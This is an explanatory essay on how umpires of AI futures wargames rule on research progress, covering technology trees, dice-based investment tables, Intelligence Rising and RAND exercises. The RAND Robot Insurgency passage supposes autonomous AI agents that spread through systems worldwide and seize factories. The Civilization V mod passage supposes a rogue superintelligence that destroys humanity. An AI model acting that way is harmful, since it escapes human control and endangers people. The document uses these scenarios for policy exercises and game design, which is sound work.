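# Adjudicating AI capability jumps and research breakthroughs in strategic games

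## What has to be decided when players do AI research in a game

In an AI futures game, people play governments, companies and other organisations through a period of future artificial intelligence development. Most such games are tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator leads players through a scenario while they make decisions in role. They borrow heavily from military wargames, which the US armed forces defined in 2006 as simulations of operations by opposing forces "using rules, data, and procedures" (reproduced by OPAnalytics). AI futures games also have opposing forces, but they have less data to draw on, and designers have had to invent most of the rules.

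The players are usually people whose work touches on AI or policy. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, described more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants, who played presidents, defence ministers, chief executives and heads of AI laboratories. In the exercise developed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, somebody also plays the AI systems. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading AI laboratories were themselves running Pentagon-style war games.

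Play proceeds in turns, each representing a span of game time. In the early games of Avin and colleagues, a turn represented one or two years, and a session of four to eight turns covered between four and 16 years. In each turn, the players negotiated, then chose private and public actions such as starting a research project, hiring away a rival's staff, spying, buying hardware or lobbying for a law. The facilitator worked out the consequences, sometimes with a random number generator, and opened the next turn with an update on the state of the world. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and newspaper reports that somebody had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The facilitator chose that result rather than deriving it from a rulebook.

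Adjudication is deciding what happens in the game world as a result of the players' actions. The person or group that does it is the umpire, also called the facilitator, game master or white cell, though some organisations split the work. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records how Pete Pellegrino of the US Naval War College divides it among control, which runs the whole event, the white cell, which plays the commands surrounding the players, and an adjudication cell, which works out results. In a small AI game, one person may do all of this and also run the non-player actors, the companies and states that no participant has taken. Will Startin, a Navy game designer, told the same forum that the basic requirement is for players' decisions to affect events and for events to influence what the players decide next. For research, that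 means ruling on whether a project succeeds, how large the advance is, and how soon it reaches rivals through diffusion, the spread of a capability by publication, theft, copying or independent discovery.

### Why research is harder to adjudicate than a battle

A battle umpire can look up combat results. Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College programme that repeatedly games naval war in the Pacific, keeps tables of them, and Craig Koerner told the forum that the numbers come from analyses of real operations, exercises, weapons trials, intelligence assessments and earlier student games. Analysts can also calibrate one model against another. For ground combat in STORM, a simulation of whole military campaigns, they take the losses from a detailed model of a notional 48-hour engagement, reduce them to coefficients, and use those to calculate what happens when other forces meet.

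Battles are hard to adjudicate too, but the umpire of AI research has less to go on. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea, since nobody has much experience of doing it. Under the old free form of the Prussian wargame, in the definition that OPAnalytics' *Use Free Kriegsspiel Rules* repeats, the umpire rules from "historical precedence, personal experience, reasoned debate and his own judgement". The history of AI research can help an umpire judge next year's modest improvement, but the outcomes that usually decide these games have no precedent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) observes that the world has not yet seen AGI and does not fully agree on what it is. The umpire also has little relevant experience of such outcomes, so must rely mostly on debate and judgement.

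Theory cannot settle how fast AI research should advance in a game, because specialists disagree about it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* divides its scenarios by whether automated AI research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off into narrower tools. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes several trajectories. In the fastest, progress takes off and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An umpire who decides what a laboratory gains by doubling its research staff is taking a side in this dispute.

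A research result can also change the game's other rules, whereas losing a carrier leaves the rules for the next naval engagement as they were. When a company builds a system that can do its engineers' work, the odds on its next project change, and so perhaps do the rules for cyberattack, espionage and the economy. Avin and colleagues found that as new capabilities opened up more and more lines of research, the choice could overwhelm players, who then picked at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or fixed on one distant technology.

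### Ways of deciding

Wargamers classify adjudication by how much freedom the umpire has. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes the standard terms from a Naval War College handbook. Under rigid adjudication, rules and data that the designers fixed beforehand determine the results. Under free adjudication, the umpire determines them by professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead umpire change or overrule the results. Hobby board games are at the rigid end, and CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that this is why people can play them without a referee.

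The most familiar rigid device for research is the technology tree, a fixed map of possible advances and their prerequisites. Avin and colleagues drew one up for what became the game Intelligence Rising. Each box in their tree is a technology, and progress on earlier boxes unlocks later ones and the products that depend on them. A research track is a simpler device, in which a team advances along a single line of numbered capability levels. With either device, the designer decides before play begins what players can discover and in what order.

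Neither device determines how fast a team progresses. Many designers use an investment table for that, which gives the chance of success for each amount of resources committed, and players roll dice for the outcome. The resources are often research units, tokens of research capacity that a team assigns to projects each turn. Avin and colleagues call theirs "talent", and each one assigned to a project earns one die. If a project succeeds when any die shows a six, for example, one unit gives a 17 per cent chance and six units give 67 per cent. Players have to ration their effort and can fail through bad luck, which is realistic enough, but the percentages are only as sound as the designer's reasons for choosing them.

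A numerical model replaces the table with equations. The umpire enters what each team has spent and reads off where it stands at the end of the turn. The attraction is speed. An early interactive version of STORM could adjudicate 30 days of ground combat within seconds. The equivalent for AI is a takeoff model, which projects how fast capability grows once AI contributes to AI research. Such a model can track far more quantities than a person can, but every result assumes the same theory of progress. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US defence research organisation, told the 2022 forum that nobody knows the parameters for models of future technology, and recommended open debate among experts.

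The remaining option is to let an expert umpire decide. Epstein recounts that Prussian-style wargames of the 1820s resolved moves with tables and dice, but that by the 1870s many umpires used their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow. At least one AI game has moved the other way. According to CSER, *Intelligence Rising* began with an expert narrating the result of every action, and codifying the game later made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise that facilitators needed.

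Free judgement is hard to apply consistently, and Epstein has measured this with AI models as the umpires. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games, kept the die rolls fixed, and varied only how the umpire set the number each roll had to reach. When the same AI umpire ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes if it had started from a rulebook number, and 14 to 16 per cent if it had set the number alone. Human umpires may be more or less consistent than this, and a consistent ruling can still be wrong. But the gap is large enough to support the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin's point, which Epstein cites, that the umpire is the dominant player because whoever resolves the moves controls the reality that everyone else sees.

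### Capability as a premise

A designer can also avoid adjudicating AI research by announcing what AI can do and asking the players how they would respond. RAND, the American policy research organisation, does this in its Day After AGI exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, across nine crisis scenarios, and said the goal was preparedness, not prediction.

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times from spring 2025 and reported on it that October. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Between 11 and 14 current and former officials and policy analysts played the senior committee of the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew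 who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun to seize factories. Every group faced these rogue agents, whatever it had recommended in the first turn. The designers set the events in the near future and told participants to assume that technology and geopolitics had otherwise barely changed.

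Because nobody had to work out how the agents came to exist, the groups could spend their two hours on the response. They most wanted to know who was responsible. If it was China, participants saw an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they could not prepare for both at once. The fixed premise also makes sessions easier to compare because all the groups faced nearly the same facts, though one consisted entirely of current and former government people and another mostly of junior analysts. RAND made small changes between runs and had only four groups, but a game in which each group produced its own technology would have given much less to compare.

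The premise also shapes the findings. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but the designers had chosen the extent of that spread. A milder scenario might have left the same people more hopeful, so their view is better evidence about this scenario than about rogue AI in general. Such an exercise also cannot show whether a different research policy would have prevented the crisis. In some sessions RAND asks participants what might have averted it, but nothing in the format checks their answers.

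*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that came closer to research itself. Over six runs, participants heard first that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have already reached it. They had to judge whether to believe the claim. They also argued over what was holding the AI companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. In a game with research rules, those recommendations would have been moves, and an umpire would have had to decide how much progress the money produced. A fixed premise does not always settle what AI can do. In the ten sessions described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the scenario supplied an AI-generated virus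 and a pandemic, but a central issue for the 119 participants was still whether AI is a game changer for biological threats or merely a force multiplier.

### Three tests

Once players do the research themselves, three situations put the most strain on any method of adjudication.

An adjudication method has to handle sudden capability jumps, which are advances much larger than the recent trend would predict for the time elapsed. A good method lets jumps happen at a defensible rate, sets their size, and leaves the game playable afterwards. The most severe case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, because each advance then changes the odds of the next. A fixed premise can include a jump of any size, but because the jump is simply declared, players learn nothing about how likely it was or whether their own choices caused it.

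Adjudicators also have to decide how limits on compute and capital affect research. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems and to do experiments. A team that runs short of chips or money should slow down, and one that buys more should speed up by an amount based on more than the designer's intuition. The recommendations in Two Moonshots show how readily players try to use compute and capital to change the pace of research. The RAND format lets players discuss this but gives them no way to find out what effect it would have.

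Unmodelled claims, in which a player asserts a technical advance that the game's rules do not cover, are the hardest to prepare for. Avin and colleagues noticed that even with a research system in place, some players innovated "around" it by proposing new products or founding new organisations. A player might also announce a training method that needs a tenth of the chips. The umpire then has to accept the claim, refuse it or allow it in exchange for in-game resources, without letting players win just because they have the best technical vocabulary. In Robot Insurgency, participants looking for a way to strike back at the rogue agents considered electromagnetic pulse weapons, and the discussion could continue because nobody had to rule on whether they would work.

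### How the purpose changes the standard

Not every game needs to do well on all three. An article in Lawfare divides the main uses of wargaming into teaching, exploration and analysis, and the umpire has to do something different for each.

In a teaching game, players need results quickly and need to see how their own choices led to them. Time is often the main constraint. Pellegrino described games with about two hours to adjudicate each move, and one in which players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. In a teaching game, a rough answer in time for the next turn is more useful than a careful one that arrives late. Even a known distortion can be acceptable if players are told about it. Avin and colleagues compress the timeline of AI progress, partly for drama, and say so in every debrief.

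A game meant to explore possible futures should allow more improbable events. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be one that the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of being taken. An umpire who rejects anything unprecedented defeats the purpose of such a game, but players have no reason to take the outcome seriously if everything is allowed. Participants at the Naval War College forum agreed that adjudication should aim for plausible rather than predictive outcomes, so that players have something sensible to plan against.

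Games that test a policy are far more demanding to adjudicate than games that explore ideas. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory presented a scheme that matches the depth of adjudication to a game's purpose. Games meant to discover or explore need only illustrative rulings. Research games vary either the capability or the concept for using it while holding the other constant, and they need rulings good enough to support a comparison. Test games hold both constant and need granular rulings, and the laboratory rarely plays them. When sponsors want firm numbers, the laboratory refers the question to specialists in modelling or experiment.

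If a ministry uses a game to find out whether export controls on chips would slow a rival's AI programme, the answer will depend largely on the designer's rule for converting chips into progress. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks warned that nobody should expect a game to credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommended using games together with models and exercises. Umpires' inconsistency also matters more when a game is meant to answer such a question. One finding from the exercise that Epstein re-adjudicated rested on only 15 rulings, and the finding's frequency changed every time an AI umpire repeated its work.

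## Technology trees and research tracks

A technology tree shows each possible advance as a box, or node, connected by lines to its prerequisites. Play the Past's *Science Grows On Trees* explains that in the computer game Civilization II, the box also lists the discovery's benefits. Each node also has a cost in the game's research currency.

Ghys (2012), in *Technology Trees*, compared four historical strategy games and interviewed their lead designers. In Age of Empires and Empire Earth, technologies form separate branches, each a straight line of upgrades, so a player can advance far along one and ignore the others. A research track is a single branch of this kind. In Civilization IV, the technologies interlock. The compass requires both iron working and sailing, while animal husbandry requires either hunting or agriculture. Players have to plan further ahead in an interlocking tree because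 a distant goal may depend on several branches.

Completing a node can open further nodes, improve what the player already has, or allow new units, buildings and actions. Nearly all the effects Ghys catalogues are benefits. An AI game also needs side effects, since many people play one to think about the harm a new system might do.

### How Intelligence Rising acquired its tree

Intelligence Rising began without a technology tree. According to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Shahar Avin got the idea from a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. For the next two years, a facilitator narrated every result, and Avin and colleagues followed the research literature to try to keep the facilitator's picture of AI sound. They then turned the exercise into a structured game at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 (Gruetzemacher, Avin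 and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*).

In the 2019 tree, research produced technologies, and development turned them into products or capabilities. Each product or capability had a card listing the technology it required and its effect on the game. Research and development used the same limited supply of talent, so a company had to choose between basic research that might transform its position and products that would earn money sooner. It could do either in secret. The designers also added a measure called "world chaos", which rose with the harmful effects of AI, including AI hype distracting governments from problems such as inequality.

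When the pandemic moved the game online, the designers simplified the tree into two lanes, which are in effect research tracks with products attached. One covers AI that models language and the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels. At the fourth, basic research leads to either AGI, which the game defines as a goal-driven agent, or Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's term for a collection of specialised AI services that together can do what a general system could. The designers call both "radically transformative AI". A team wins if it develops either one safely, but everyone loses if a team develops one without sufficient safety measures.

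Intelligence Rising's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, include three sample cards from the first level of the language lane. If the team playing Alphabet assigns its talent to General Language Model and rolls successfully, the card adds one to the team's talent. The team can then develop Prompt Continuation, a product that adds one to its budget, or Automated Propaganda, a capability that adds one to its soft power, which it can use to shape opinion, attract researchers and influence laws. It can also skip both and put its talent, including the new unit, into the next level.

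The extra talent makes the next success more likely, so a team that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. The designers had DeepMind in mind. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in 2019 its breakthroughs were attracting other talented researchers, which made further breakthroughs more likely. After the later rise of OpenAI and Anthropic, they concluded that the advantage was less absolute than they had thought.

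The online version replaced general chaos with predefined "concerns", the harmful consequences of particular applications, which players can spend actions to reduce. Unaddressed concerns lower a global stability score. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the designers' example, has fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of hostile acts between the United States and China. If it reaches zero, all teams lose. Because the rules specify the damage, the umpire does not have to persuade a sceptical player that a profitable product also caused harm.

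Facilitators still had to judge everything that players did outside the technology tree, and they differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. In 2023 the designers added a second tree for policies to govern advanced AI.

### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games of the online version, some of them in person, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players. To draw lessons from them, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator a summary of that facilitator's records. The facilitators then wrote separate answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept recurring in play, and how their own views had changed. The three then met to group their answers and agree on what they meant.

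Teams usually raced one another. Companies recruited researchers, poached them from one another and favoured projects that would increase their research capacity. They also stole research, or had governments steal it for them. They tended to leave safety work until they were close to the fourth level, then tried to get others to pay for it. Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, and each then rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe. In almost every game the facilitator offered the deploying team the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

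It is hard to know how much of this behaviour came from the players and how much from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments took the initiative, so the design partly explains their observation that governments usually reacted too late. The refusals to delay are better evidence about the players, who were free to choose otherwise and many of whom knew the arguments for caution. But a team that waits on its last turn gives up its chance of winning and gets no benefit from a safer world later, so a game with a different final turn might have produced different choices.

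The paper discloses its other weaknesses. The three facilitators had helped design the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. They also shared lessons between sessions, so they did not reach their conclusions independently. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The paper leaves out games that used the policy tree. It is best read as a set of experienced umpires' impressions, though most designers of AI games have even less evidence to work from.

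### A fast tree that turned out to be about right

In 2019 and 2020, the facilitators deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than expected, and a short timeline kept the political setting familiar. They did not intend the pace to be accurate, but by 2024 they had concluded, to their "chagrin", that it was closer to what had happened than their own estimates were.

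The designers made this judgement about their own work, and they did not publish a list of nodes with predicted and actual dates for others to score. Four broad levels are also easier to match to events than 40 narrow ones. The direction of the error is credible, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters also underestimated how well AI would perform on benchmarks over the next few years.

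Events since 2024 have not made the tree look too fast. With two-year turns, a game that opened in 2020 would be in its fourth turn at the end of 2026, and the introductory slides allow for four to six turns. The game's schedule would therefore have radically transformative AI arriving between 2026 and 2031. By late 2026, AI systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. These systems are hard to place on the tree because they are far beyond most people in some fields but are not the all-purpose agent of the fourth level, but a tree based on the slower estimates of 2019 would already be out of date.

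The tree's layout has held up less well than its pace. From late 2024, AI companies made large gains by using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through problems. An umpire using separate lanes for language and reinforcement learning would have had to decide which had advanced or credit both for the same project. A node that required progress in both would have represented these gains better.

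The choice of teams has also dated. The designers made Alphabet and Microsoft the playable American companies and included startups only as outside shocks, but small companies produced many of the leading systems. They had picked Microsoft mainly for its 2019 investment in OpenAI and assumed the partnership would last. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, players could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek, but AI was still changing too fast for the game's makers to keep up.

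### Open, hidden, random and shared trees

A more detailed tree might have covered some of these developments, but players would have found it harder to use. Players who picked at random from the crowded 2019 tree, or took the first adequate option, were partly reacting to the game's design. Avin and colleagues thought this behaviour might also reflect a real difficulty. If AI speeds up AI research, laboratories could face more promising directions than they can sensibly compare. Reducing the tree to two lanes makes the choice easier for players but removes that problem from the game. Commercial designers have found other ways to limit the choice.

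Civilization uses an open tree, so players can see every technology from the start and plan a route to the one they want. This is good for teaching, because a player can trace a late success back to an early decision. Players also know what the next several breakthroughs will be and that all of them are possible, which no research director knows.

The standard rules of Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri (1999) hide the technology tree from players, who set a broad priority, such as exploration or conquest, and let the game pick the technology. They therefore cannot head straight for a particular weapon. An AI game could do the same by letting a team choose between, say, safer systems and more autonomous ones, then having the umpire reveal what the work produced. However, players may feel they have little control over the research, and an umpire who chooses the results has considerable power over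 the story.

Stellaris, a 2016 game about running a space empire, draws research options at random. In each field, the player chooses from a short list, usually of three technologies, that the empire already qualifies for. Some technologies are less likely to appear than others. The short list keeps players from facing too many options but still leaves them a real decision, and two teams with the same resources can end up with different technologies. A facilitator could copy this system with a shuffled deck of cards. It would be less suitable for comparing policies, since a team might do well because of the cards it drew.

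In Terra Invicta, a strategy game in which rival factions respond to an alien arrival, all factions contribute basic research to the same global technologies. The largest contributor to each technology chooses what the world studies next. Each faction then works privately on engineering projects that the shared research has made possible. This resembles a field in which scientists publish and companies compete over products. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that AI research has become much more secretive since 2019, so this model suits AI less well now than it would have then.

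### A risk counter for the whole world

Avin had also tried adding AI to an existing technology tree. In 2018, CSER released Superintelligence, a modification of Civilization V that Avin managed and Shai Shapira programmed. It adds AI to the later part of the game, and PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* reported the makers' advice to start in the modern era to see the mod's full effects.

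In the ordinary game, a player can win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The modification replaces this with a race to accumulate enough AI research points, which players earn from certain buildings. Every AI research centre on the map also adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but players can build research centres long before they unlock safety centres. Military AI gives its owner an advantage in war and raises the risk for everyone.

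The counter tracks the danger in this game from what all the players have built together, whereas a node belongs to the player who completes it. A cautious player can therefore lose because of a reckless one. An umpire can add such a counter to almost any tree without a theory of how a particular system would go wrong.

The weakness of an AI risk counter is that every player can see it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, a reviewer objected that much of the real danger comes from not knowing when AI could get out of control, while the game tells players exactly where the limit is. The reviewer also had such a large lead over the other civilisations that waiting for safety centres was easy, so the intended dilemma never arose. The reviewer conceded that a long game which might end without warning would not be much fun. An umpire can solve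 this more easily in a facilitated game by keeping the limit secret and giving players unreliable warnings as the counter rises. Intelligence Rising instead puts the uncertainty at the end, in the safety roll.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, classes the modification and Stellaris as simulators in which AI is one technology among many. Players can see how AI interacts with diplomacy and resources, but they explore a future that the programmers have already built. Avin wanted experts and audiences to imagine AI futures together and concluded that role-play was the way to do it, which led to Intelligence Rising.

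### The charge of determinism

Scholars of technology object more broadly that trees reflect technological determinism, the view that technology follows an inevitable course and drives social change. Historians have largely abandoned this view, but Ghys finds it in technology trees in three ways. Trees put technologies in a fixed order. They make social changes follow from inventions, as when bronze working in Civilization IV permits slavery. Some games also define civilisations by the technologies they can or cannot have.

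A fixed order of technologies can produce odd results. Ghys followed the links in Civilization IV and found that a society must discover mysticism before it can build robots. Soren Johnson, the game's lead designer, volunteered a more serious example. The tree requires the alphabet for literature, which would have ruled out Chinese literature. The first three Civilization games also put the alphabet and writing in the wrong order. In Age of Empires, Persia cannot develop coinage, although historically it was known for introducing coins on a large scale. Bruce Shelley, the game's co-designer, admitted the error and explained that coinage had worked better for another civilisation in the game.

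Johnson's defence was that "players need a strong sense of deterministic progression". Unless they know that investing in gunpowder will lead to musketeers, they have no reason to choose one path over another. Rick Goodman, who led the design of Age of Empires and Empire Earth, argued that even straight branches give players meaningful choices because they can pursue one and neglect the rest. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* adds the practical reason that a tree of inevitable advances is much easier to design than a system in which society shapes technology. It cites the medieval game Crusader Kings II as evidence that the harder design is possible. *On Being Stuck in Sid Meier's Civilization* (2023) criticises historical games for promising players the past as a playground and then denying them the freedom to experiment with it radically.

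Johnson is right that players need reliable consequences, but a tree can provide them without being accurate. The best evidence is how little the four games agree. On average, each shares only about a third of its technologies with any of the others. Of the 35 technologies that appear in more than one game, only five have similar effects. The printing press increases knowledge in one game and wealth in another, and in a third it lets priests convert other priests. All three effects have some basis in history, and the designers chose differently even though they knew how history had turned out. Designers of AI trees don't know how AI will develop, so two competent teams would probably draw very different trees.

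In an AI game, where the technology tree ends matters more than the order of its nodes. Both of the final systems in Intelligence Rising are radically transformative, so players may infer from the layout that enough research will get them there. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves tell policymakers that "there is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow". A designer who agrees could include lines of research that end before reaching a transformative system, or give a major advance two alternative prerequisites, as in Civilization IV, where either flight or artillery leads to rocketry. The designer could also prepare two trees and secretly choose one before the session, so that experienced players can't rely on what happened last time.

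Players sometimes depart from a technology tree's intended order without inventing products outside it. In Age of Empires, competitive players found that gathering berries and hunting produced food more efficiently than farming, so they stopped building farms in the early game and advanced faster.

### When research skips a level

A fixed order works worst when progress is sudden. If a team must complete each level before starting the next, it cannot jump from the first level to the third, no matter how much it spends or how well it rolls. If the rules also allow only one level per two-year turn, four levels take at least eight years. The tree then limits the pace of research, though the designer may have meant it only to show which levels depend on which.

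A designer can loosen the limit by letting a team attempt several levels in one turn, or by carrying an exceptional success over to the next node. The team still passes through every level, but faster, which suits a jump caused by rapid work along a known path, such as AI speeding up its own development. If a discovery makes the intermediate steps unnecessary, the umpire has to award the later node directly. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising already do something similar when they announce that somebody has independently made a breakthrough.

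When a team skips levels of the tree, the umpire has to decide whether it also gets what was on them. The 2019 tree separates research from development, which suggests a workable answer. The team gets the basic technologies it skipped, since the new one presumably contains or replaces them. It does not get the skipped products, which still take time and talent to build, or the skipped safety research. The team then has a very powerful system but little income from it and a poor chance on the safety roll, and the other players have a turn to react.

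## Investment tables and dice

A technology tree shows what a team can research next, and an investment table gives the team's chance of completing that research this turn. Many games replace the printed table with a number of dice and a target to roll, which together determine the odds.

### From research units to a chance of success

Under the 2019 rules that Avin and colleagues describe, each research unit on a project earns one die. According to the introductory slides for Intelligence Rising, the dice are six-sided and a 5 or 6 is a success. The full rulebook is not public, so we are inferring that these rules apply together. Neither source specifies how many successes a project needs, so we first assume that one is enough.

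Each die then succeeds one time in three, and the project fails only if every die fails. With n dice, the chance of failure is (2/3)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)^n. One die gives a 33 per cent chance of success, three give 70 per cent and five give 87 per cent.

A designer who thinks 87 per cent is too generous can require two successes. The project then also fails if exactly one die succeeds, which has a chance of n × (1/3) × (2/3)^(n−1). With five dice, the chance is 13 per cent for no successes, 33 per cent for exactly one and 54 per cent for two or more. The last column below gives the odds when only a 6 counts, as in the board game Axis & Allies.

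| Dice | At least one 5 or 6 | At least two 5s or 6s | At least one 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 31% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% | 60% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% | 67% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% | 77% |

When a project needs one success, an extra die matters only if all the others fail, so each die adds two thirds as much as the one before it. The first die adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 22, and the third adds 15. When a project needs two successes, the first die adds nothing, the second adds 11 points, and the third and fourth add 15 each before returns begin to fall. Requiring two successes would suit research with a minimum scale, such as training a very large model.

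Diminishing returns also limit how far a leading team can pull ahead on a single project. In Intelligence Rising, a team that completes General Language Model gets an extra research unit. This raises its chance of the next success from 70 to 80 per cent if it had three units, but only from 91 to 94 per cent if it had six. The leader can still use the extra unit to start another project.

### Concentrating and splitting

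Suppose a team has six units and two equally useful projects, each needing one success. Putting all six on one project gives a 91 per cent chance of completing it. Putting three on each gives a 70 per cent chance of completing each project and a 50 per cent chance of completing both. The chance of completing at least one is still 91 per cent, because all six dice would have to fail either way. Splitting is therefore worse only if the team needs one project in particular.

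If each project needs two successes, the team should put all its dice on one project. Six dice on one project give a 65 per cent chance of completing it, while three dice on each of two projects give only a 45 per cent chance of completing at least one. If every company in a game bets on a single project, the success rule may be the reason, and an observer may learn very little about how companies behave.

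Players can also concentrate units over time by saving them for one large roll, and the arithmetic is the same. Rolling three dice now and three next turn gives a 45 per cent chance of completing at least one project, while rolling all six next turn gives a 65 per cent chance. Intelligence Rising prevents this by requiring teams to assign all their research units every turn.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

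Under the simplest rule, no progress carries over from a failed roll. Commercial designers have tried several alternatives, and Axis & Allies, a board game about the Second World War, has used more than one. In Renegade Game Studios' *Axis & Allies* (2024), the rulebook for the Anniversary Edition, a player may buy researchers for five units of the game's money each. The player rolls one die per researcher each turn. If any die shows a 6, the player gets an advance and gives up all the researchers. Otherwise the player keeps them and may buy more next turn. Another roll selects the advance from a chart of six, and nobody can gain more than one advance in a turn.

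According to *Axis & Allies Anniversary Edition Rules Changes*, the older Revised edition charged the same price for dice that lasted only one turn, but it let players name the advance they wanted before rolling. A player who bought one die per turn under that rule would spend 30 on average for each success. With researchers who stay, a player who adds one per turn rolls one die, then two, then three. By the end of the third turn, that player has spent at most 15 and had the same 67 per cent chance of success as someone who spent 30 on six dice at once. Buying a single researcher and waiting costs five in all and takes six turns on average.

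In *The Research & Development Rule*, a discussion on an Axis & Allies forum, one player says they spend no more than five per turn because a turn can bring only one advance. Another recommends buying one researcher each round so that the dice build up cheaply. This is good play, but it makes research a small, routine expense that hardly competes with anything else. If a designer wants players to agonise over research spending, researchers should cost something to keep.

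Choosing the advance at random makes it hard to aim for a particular weapon. A single researcher has a one in 36 chance of producing long-range aircraft on the first turn. But the same forum player says getting them in the first two turns is devastating, partly because they work immediately. Tournament rules by the game's designer, Larry Harris, delay each new development until after that turn's fighting, so opponents have a chance to respond.

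If each turn's roll is separate, a team that keeps its researchers is no closer to an answer after three failures than it was at the beginning. To represent knowledge that builds up, a designer can have teams add their dice to a running total until it reaches the project's target. If a project needs 21 points and a team rolls three dice per turn, it cannot finish in the first turn, but it has a 55 per cent chance of finishing by the second and a 99 per cent chance by the third. A team that instead rolls one die per turn and needs a 5 or 6 waits three turns on average, but it has a 33 per cent chance of finishing in the first turn and a 30 per cent chance of still waiting after three. A running total suits engineering work with a known goal, but it is a poor model of research that might not work at all.

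GMT Games' *Research & Diplomacy Tables* (2018), written for the board game A World at War, combine partial progress with the possibility of failure. In general research, a result of 8 or more is a breakthrough, while results from 2 to 7 give the team a bonus of one to six, with higher results giving larger bonuses. Riskier projects can also end. A result of 1 to 3 cancels work on jets or rockets, and causes a core meltdown in work on the controlled nuclear reaction. Success can also make the next step harder, since each level of air defence a side has reached subtracts one from its next attempt.

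The same tables limit crash programmes. A country can put only one research point into an advanced project in the first year, two in the second, and so on. If it starts on the controlled reaction in 1941, it can invest ten points by the end of 1944, but if it starts in 1943 it can invest only three. A rich country therefore can't make up for a late start by spending more. But this leaves a loophole, because players have a reason to put one point into a distant project early just to raise their later allowance.

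Compensating players for failed research rolls changes how research feels as well as how fast it goes. In *FAQ and questions*, a forum thread about a home-made Axis & Allies variant, the designer says that compensating some failed rolls makes technology seem like a risky investment instead of a "naked gamble". In an AI game, whether to compensate a failure depends on what the failed project would leave behind. A laboratory whose training run disappoints still has its data, its code and some idea of what went wrong, so a complete loss would usually be too harsh.

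### Why adding dice rarely produces a jump

None of these rules determines how large an advance is. One obvious method is to add up the dice, which gives more progress to teams with more research units but almost rules out capability jumps.

A die averages 3.5 and can't show more than 6, so the total of any number of dice can't exceed 1.71 times its average, and an advance of twice the expected size is impossible. The chance of reaching one and a half times the average falls from 17 per cent with one die to 4.6 per cent with three, 0.7 per cent with five and about one in 3,100 with ten. High and low dice offset one another more completely as more are rolled, so the best-funded laboratory has the steadiest progress in the game. This is the wrong result if the designer expects surprises to come from the leader.

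Counting successes leaves somewhat more room for unusually high results. Ten dice that each succeed on a 5 or 6 average 3.3 successes, and about 2 per cent of rolls produce seven or more, over twice the average.

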